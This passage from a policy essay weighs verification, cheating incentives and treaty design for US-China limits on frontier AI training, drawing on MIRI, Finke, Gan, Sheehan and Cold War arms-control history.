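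His argument is strongest for data centres that are already known. A Chinese developer could break a cap inside one without any satellite detecting it, while an American developer that tried the same would have to worry about prosecutors, reporters and its own staff. If a lead in AI turned out to be permanent, the United States could not correct its mistake.

But Sacks treats all AI commitments alike, even though rivals can check some far better than others. China could hide the size of a training run much more easily than the construction of an enormous data centre.

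A leader that paused would not lose its lead immediately. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and owes 81% of its early progress to ideas that spread from the leader. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up. Gan took the six- and 12-month figures from the AI Futures Project's guesses and calculated the 81% from them, so none of these figures is a measurement.

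The model is more useful for showing how that margin shrinks. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and after two years the follower could catch up in less than six months. If it had as many chips as the leader from the start, it would need only 4.4 months. Sacks is therefore right that an American president should worry about a long pause that nobody can check, especially if China gets more chips, but a short pause is much less risky.

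Sacks has also encouraged American companies to slow down on their own. Asianet Newsable reports that when Dario Amodei and Sam Altman spoke in favour of pacing AI development, he told them to go ahead and do it, since their own companies set the frontier. If they took his advice, the United States would give up some of its lead and get nothing from China in return. He could answer that a company can speed up again as soon as China gains on it, while a treaty would bind the government. But a short agreement with an easy exit would preserve most of that freedom.

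### A strict cap, with inspectors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the lowest cap and some of the strictest checks. It believes superintelligence built with today's methods would lead to human extinction, so one secret project could undo everyone else's restraint. If only some countries joined, the reckless ones would advance while the careful ones slowed down. MIRI would therefore require members to put their chips in monitored clusters, accept inspections within 24 hours and deny chips to countries that don't join.

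Whether a leaky limit is any use depends on how dangerous each training run is. Suppose developers would otherwise do ten very large runs, each with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.98^10 = about 18%

If developers would otherwise do ten training runs, each with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, a limit that stopped eight of them would reduce the total risk even if the other two went ahead in secret, unless each secret run had a risk of almost 10%. Secret projects may well be more careless than open ones, but they would have to be nearly five times as dangerous to cancel out the benefit. If each run instead had a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, two runs would be almost as dangerous as ten. MIRI's view of superintelligence is closer to this second case, and on its assumptions a weakly verified limit could delay the disaster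 but would probably not prevent it.

Even so, MIRI's plan would begin before inspections are perfect, with transparency and confidence-building measures, while countries developed the means of verification and gradually took on more commitments. A weakly checked limit could fit into that early stage. But governments might stop there, because the limit would let them claim they had dealt with the problem.

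### Acting in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) doubts that the two countries can currently agree on binding limits with real force. He suggests "AI safety in parallel", in which each government reduces the dangers of its own AI to protect its own country, whatever the other does. They would exchange information about emerging threats and how to test models for dangerous abilities. He would treat a binding agreement as a bonus.

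This needs no trust and very little verification. Sheehan thinks each side can soon tell, in a long technical conversation, whether the other has thought about a risk, though he doesn't expect American officials to believe Chinese ones who say they take it seriously. Without any contact, each government would assume the other was ignoring safety in order to win.

Some exchanges would help a rival build better AI, and Sheehan accepts this if the gain in safety is much larger. For example, he would want even adversaries to use a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

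His approach works best for precautions that a country would take anyway. Testing a model for its ability to design a virus protects Americans even if China tests nothing. But much of the benefit of cancelling a large training run depends on the rival holding back too. In the assurance game described earlier, a state that cares only about its own security and expects the other to race will also race. Safety in parallel could change that expectation, but by itself it gives no developer a reason to train a smaller model.

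Sheehan also opposes relaxing American chip controls in exchange for Chinese safety measures, because he thinks a half-hearted concession wouldn't produce real safety work. His argument makes sense for research and testing, which officials can do badly on purpose. It is less convincing for a cap, which limits training runs even if developers comply reluctantly. Chips are also one of the few things the United States could offer China in exchange for a cap.

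### A rough deal now

Others would accept a crude limit if it came soon. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the blog Continuations, proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. It argues that the next stage of the race depends on huge additions of computing power, so even a crude limit would cause a significant delay. It also says Americans would welcome the deal, because people on both the left and the right dislike new data centres.

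Continuations proposes verifying the limit through declared sites, chip accounting and inspections, as in the nuclear non-proliferation system. The limit would still have some effect if China refused the inspections, because satellites can show buildings and cooling plants. Governments could then use the resulting delay to develop better checks.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes another way to start before everything is settled, in which countries would first accept a compute cap and create an organisation to work out when it would be safe to raise it. He takes the idea from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before agreeing on particular cuts. Because AI is developing much faster, Finke would have the restrictions in place from the first day.

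Under any rough deal, the delay could pass without anyone building the inspections. The biological weapons treaty has gone without them for half a century. A government that wanted to avoid inspections could agree to the limit and let talks on inspections drag on. An expiry date would help, because the limit would lapse unless the two sides had made progress in those talks.

### What Beijing wants

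Chinese leaders often talk about AI safety, but usually alongside China's right to develop. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* summarised a speech in which Xi Jinping said that countries should keep AI secure and controllable, and called for openness, mutual learning and a fairer system of global governance. The day before, representatives of 29 countries had signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Neither the spokesman's account of the speech nor his description of the organisation includes a limit on training or a way to check one.

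After meeting Trump in November, Xi called for more coordination against AI risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The same article reports that two Chinese ministries had objected to new American restrictions on renting advanced chips.

Beijing is most hostile to proposals that would preserve the American lead. When Amodei combined his call for a slowdown with a call to keep restricting chip sales, the foreign ministry accused people like him of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Sacks says China has already rejected a slowdown. These public statements from Beijing reject an American plan to hold China back, which isn't quite the same as rejecting a slowdown, though Beijing has never said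 it would accept an equal limit either.

In September, Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, wrote that the United States and China could have substantive talks only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked on its own companies, the Associated Press reports. This may be an excuse for delay, but Washington could meet the condition without trusting anyone.

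China's position also affects which limits are negotiable. A cap on the size of training runs would hold American developers back while Chinese developers caught up. Equal limits on new data centres would preserve the American advantage, so Beijing would probably demand a higher limit for China. Japan accepted a smaller fleet than Britain and the United States in 1922 but abandoned the arrangement 14 years later.

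### Would one side keep the limit and the other cheat?

The historical record gives some support to Sacks's fear of unequal compliance. The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme while bound by a treaty that the United States mostly kept.

Openness makes a difference because a secret has to survive for years. Suppose a hidden training project had a 50% chance of staying secret for a year in the United States and a 90% chance in China. The chances of its lasting three years would be:

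United States: 0.5^3 = about 13%

China: 0.9^3 = about 73%

Those percentages are invented, but even a modest difference in secrecy becomes large over time. American leaders would know this, so they might comply more carefully.

But the harm from unequal compliance depends on how much the compliant side gives up. If a cap is higher than any run American developers are planning, China gains nothing when they comply. The harm grows as the cap gets tighter, so the limits that would slow developers most are also the most dangerous for one side to follow alone. American chip controls reduce the harm by limiting how far a Chinese developer could exceed the cap, unless smuggled chips make up the difference.

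### False reassurance

A government may relax because it has a signed agreement and no evidence of cheating. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival will cheat this year. It has a 50% chance of noticing a cheat and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about an honest rival. If the year passes quietly, the chance that the rival cheated is:

0.10 × 0.50 ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.95) = about 5.5%

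A quiet year should therefore reduce the government's suspicion by a little less than half. The government would be wrong to treat it as proof of compliance and cut spending on intelligence or its own readiness.

The United States made something like this mistake when it let its Nevada site fall out of readiness during the nuclear testing pause. But rivals have been too suspicious at least as often, as the United States was about Soviet missiles and Soviet compliance with the 150-kiloton limit. Many American officials are already sure that China would cheat, so complacency in Washington seems unlikely at first. It would be more likely after several quiet years, when a secret project might also be close to finishing.

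### Driving projects into secrecy

A limit could push developers to hide work that they now do openly, much as the 1963 test ban led countries to move nuclear tests underground.

AI developers have less openness to lose, since most of the leading ones already conceal the size of their training runs. Companies that need customers would also be reluctant to hide a whole model, so a secret project would more likely belong to a government. Moving a run into secret might make it riskier, because fewer outsiders would be checking for dangerous behaviour.

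A low cap gives any developer that intends to exceed it a strong reason to hide its training runs, while a duty to declare large runs gives an honest developer no such reason because it is still allowed to train the model.

### Spoiling the chances of a later agreement

If a weak limit failed publicly, voters and legislators might refuse to support a better one, much as some observers lost faith in every AI company's promises when Anthropic dropped its own.

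Governments have made new agreements with countries that abandoned earlier ones, though they usually asked for better checks the next time. In 1963, two years after the Soviet Union broke off an unverified pause in nuclear testing, Kennedy signed a test ban with the Soviets that covered only the tests American instruments could detect.

In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviet Union denied the violation until 1989. During the dispute, the two countries agreed to destroy all their medium-range missiles and let inspectors watch. A discovered violation may therefore strengthen the case for inspections, but that helps little if the violation has already given the violator a decisive lead.

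### Six kinds of limit

Governments could choose limits that outsiders can see, or limits that are hardly worth breaking. The six designs below differ on both counts.

| Design | What rivals need to see | Likely change in conduct | Gain from cheating | If nobody notices a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | The incident | Closer monitoring of models, faster warnings | Avoiding embarrassment | Rivals respond late or blame the wrong party |
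| Advance declaration of large runs | Whether a run took place | Better records and less secrecy, but the same runs | Surprise | Rivals lose their warning |
| Matched unilateral steps | A cancelled project or a new law | Each side postpones something it can resume | Small if the steps are small | One side has waited for nothing |
| Limits on new data centres | Construction | Slower growth in total computing power | More chips than rivals | A lasting advantage, though a large site is hard to hide |
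| High cap, about 10^27 FLOP | What the largest sites are doing | The biggest developers stop enlarging their runs | A better model than anyone may legally train | A lead of perhaps a year or more |
| Low cap, about 10^24 FLOP | What even small sites are doing | Most frontier training stops | Little from a small breach, a great deal from a large one | Depends on the size of the breach |

### Notices and declarations

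The United States has proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says the two governments would only need to recognise that they share weaknesses, not to trust each other first. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power station, a quick message might keep Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack.

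In November, nobody had publicly defined an "incident" or said who would answer the hotline. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu asking whether the term covers a stolen model, a break-in or a market crash. Earlier hotlines have worked poorly. When American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts.

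Incident notices would affect developers mainly through domestic law. A government can't report an incident that a company has hidden from it, so it would have to make companies watch for incidents and report them. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubts that competition would change much, because companies on both sides would still press for an advantage.

Advance declaration would go further. In Daley's example, developers would have to declare any run above a certain size before starting it, and monitors would then watch the run. He calls this kind of advance warning a weaker bargain than a cap, because both countries could continue to develop AI. Without the monitors, each government would have only the other's declaration, but it could still check that declaration against leaks, satellite images and released models.

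A developer would also have less reason to lie, since it could legally do the run after declaring it. The only benefit of hiding the run would be surprise. If a company later released a model that had obviously needed a large run, a missing declaration would be easier to prove than the exact number of FLOP. Secret military projects would have the strongest reason not to declare their runs, which are the ones rivals would most want to know about.

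### Limiting construction

A limit on new data centres is much easier to monitor than a cap on training runs. In Gan's model, growth in computing power shortens the response time, and a limit on construction would slow that growth. But it would work more slowly than a cap, with little immediate effect on the size of runs, because developers could still train on the chips they already had.

A limit on gigawatts would still let developers add computing power as chips became more efficient. Epoch AI's figures for Google's Omaha site imply that one gigawatt would run about 830,000 H100-equivalents now and 2.3 million in 2028. Companies could also replace old chips inside existing buildings, which satellite images would not show. Governments would have to lower the permitted gigawatts as chips improved, or count the chips as well.

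### High caps and low caps

A high cap is easier to check, but a breach would bring an immediate reward. Honest developers would already be training just below 10^27 FLOP, so a run five times larger would probably produce the best model in the world. If efficiency improved threefold a year, rivals who kept to the cap would need this long to catch up:

log 5 ÷ log 3 = about 1.5 years

A low cap looks hopeless without inspections because almost any developer could break it unseen. But Scher and colleagues would let people go on using existing models, so a cheat would gain little until its secret model was better than those. A site with 1,000 H100s, running for a whole year at 40% of full speed, would reach about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 13 times the cap but only a fortieth of the estimated size of Grok 4. At the same rate of improvement, a run that small would take more than three years to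 become good enough to match Grok 4:

log 40 ÷ log 3 = about 3.4 years

The breaches that are hardest to detect would therefore be fairly harmless at first, at least for models trained from scratch. Further training is more worrying, because a cheat could take one of the best existing models and improve it on a few hundred chips. A low cap also gives a much larger advantage to anyone who exceeds it by a wide margin. If honest developers stopped at 10^24 FLOP while a secret project used 5 × 10^27 in one run, no plausible gain in efficiency would let the honest developers catch up quickly.

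For a first agreement without inspectors, advance declarations and a limit on new construction look like the safest combination. Adding a high cap would restrain the largest developers but increase the temptation to cheat. A low cap should wait until there are inspectors, because countries that complied would give up too much with too little evidence that others were complying.

### The nuclear cuts of 1991 and 1992

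Countries have taken matched steps without verification before. In July 1991, after nine years of talks, the United States and the Soviet Union signed START, a long-range nuclear weapons treaty with detailed inspections. In August, a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed and the Soviet Union began to break up. Many thousands of its smaller, short-range nuclear weapons were spread across several republics, and President George H. W. Bush didn't want to spend another nine years negotiating about them.

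On September 27, 1991, Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-based missiles. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but didn't wait for an answer. Eight days later, Gorbachev made similar promises, which also covered nuclear mines and some air-defence warheads. Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended the promises for Russia in January 1992. These announcements, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, didn't provide for inspections or an exchange of figures.

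Both sides did much of what they had promised. By July 1992 the United States had brought home the roughly 2,000 ground-based weapons and taken the naval ones off its ships. It dismantled its last nuclear artillery shells in 2003. By May 1992 Russian troops had moved all the short-range warheads out of the other former Soviet republics, whose governments could see them leave.

It is much less certain how many weapons Russia destroyed. It later said it had cut its short-range nuclear arsenal by three-quarters, but it never published the original number. Outside estimates for 1991 range from about 15,000 to almost 22,000 warheads, so the cut could have been anywhere from about 11,000 to about 16,000. In 2004 an American official, Stephen Rademaker, said Russia had not completely kept its promises about weapons for its ground forces. The Russian foreign ministry replied that the promises had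 been a goodwill gesture, not an obligation.

Both countries also had other reasons to act. Germany had reunited and Soviet troops were leaving eastern Europe, so American short-range missiles in Germany could now reach little except friendly countries. Soviet leaders feared losing control of their own warheads, many of which were old. The two countries would have given up some of these weapons anyway, but probably not all of them and not within a few months.

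The initiatives were fast partly because neither president risked much. If one side had cheated, the other's thousands of long-range missiles would still have deterred an attack. An AI developer that gave up its most powerful model might have no such protection, so the first steps in AI should be easy to see and small enough that a rival's cheating would do little harm. For example, an American president could delay the next stage of one very large data centre for six months and offer to extend the delay if China postponed a similar site.

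Bush and Gorbachev never declared how many weapons they had at the start, so nobody could later work out how many were missing. Before any AI cuts, each government could avoid this problem by publishing the size of its developers' largest training runs and the number of chips those developers own. The figures might be false, but later evidence could contradict them.

Matched steps are easy to reverse, which makes them easier for governments to begin but makes the results less reliable. In 2023, with no treaty to prevent it, Congress ordered work on a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, the kind of weapon that Bush had brought ashore.

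### How long should a limit last?

Finke looked at how earlier agreements end, including the naval, nuclear and climate treaties, and found that none specifies what would have to happen for the parties to declare its goal met. Most only provide a way for an unhappy member to leave.

He recommends that a compute cap initially last five years. During that time, the new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and serious harm to society. If the members couldn't agree on these, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. Finke notes that developers who expect the cap to expire can prepare to race on the day it does.

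Five years is a long time for a limit that is hard to verify. In Gan's main example, cooperation remains worthwhile for 18.9 months, after which a secret advance would leave too little time to respond. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that period to 31.8 months, while doubling it would make cooperation not worthwhile even at the start. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the exact months mean little, but the pattern suggests that countries with poor monitoring should agree to shorter terms.

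Efficiency points the same way. If it improved threefold a year, a fixed cap of 10^27 FLOP would after five years allow models that would once have needed 243 times as much computation. To keep the same models out of reach, governments would have to lower the cap to:

10^27 ÷ 3^5 = about 4 × 10^24 FLOP

A developer with 1,000 H100s could reach that in about four months, at a site that satellites would probably miss. Rivals would then hardly be able to monitor a cap that they could monitor fairly well when they signed it. A term of one or two years, with a review of the threshold before each renewal, would let them leave the agreement before that happened. MIRI would instead let a technical body change the threshold at once, for 30 days unless the members' council objected. That is faster, but neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to give a committee so much power over its companies at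 the start.

### Leaving and responding to a breach

Finke would let a member withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. He chose four months because the fastest-built leading AI data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement started building one, the members should have time to leave and stay ahead. He would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically catch up.

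MIRI's terms for leaving are much harsher. A departing country would spend 12 months helping to make its large chip clusters harmless, and the others could still act against it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. This would discourage leaving if inspections were good, but if they were weak, a government that wanted to race would do better to stay in and cheat than to announce its departure and lose its chips. Finke similarly warns that countries are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little freedom. A weakly verified limit therefore needs an easy exit, so that a government that changes its mind has less reason to stay and cheat.

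Notice periods also get weaker as computing power grows. With the chips Epoch projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028, a departing country could secretly finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about a month, long before its notice expired.

Daley wants the parties to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what will follow. He suggests a quick way to demand an explanation, followed by gradually increasing penalties, such as closer inspection or loss of access to each other's markets. Without inspectors, the accused country could still offer evidence, such as chip records or a visit to the suspected site. If its answer was unconvincing, the other country could raise its own cap for six months and keep the rest of the agreement.

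Increasing the penalties gradually makes sense because a single alarm is poor evidence. With the figures used earlier for false reassurance, the chance that a rival had really cheated after one alarm would be:

0.10 × 0.50 ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) = about 53%

A single alarm is enough to justify asking hard questions, but it is far too little to justify the later steps in MIRI's plan, which go from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware. The target would be innocent nearly half the time. A second, independent alarm would raise the chance of real cheating to about 92%.

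A second way of detecting violations has to be independent of the first. American analysts had readings from hundreds of Soviet nuclear tests, but they misinterpreted all of them in the same way because they misunderstood the rock beneath Kazakhstan.
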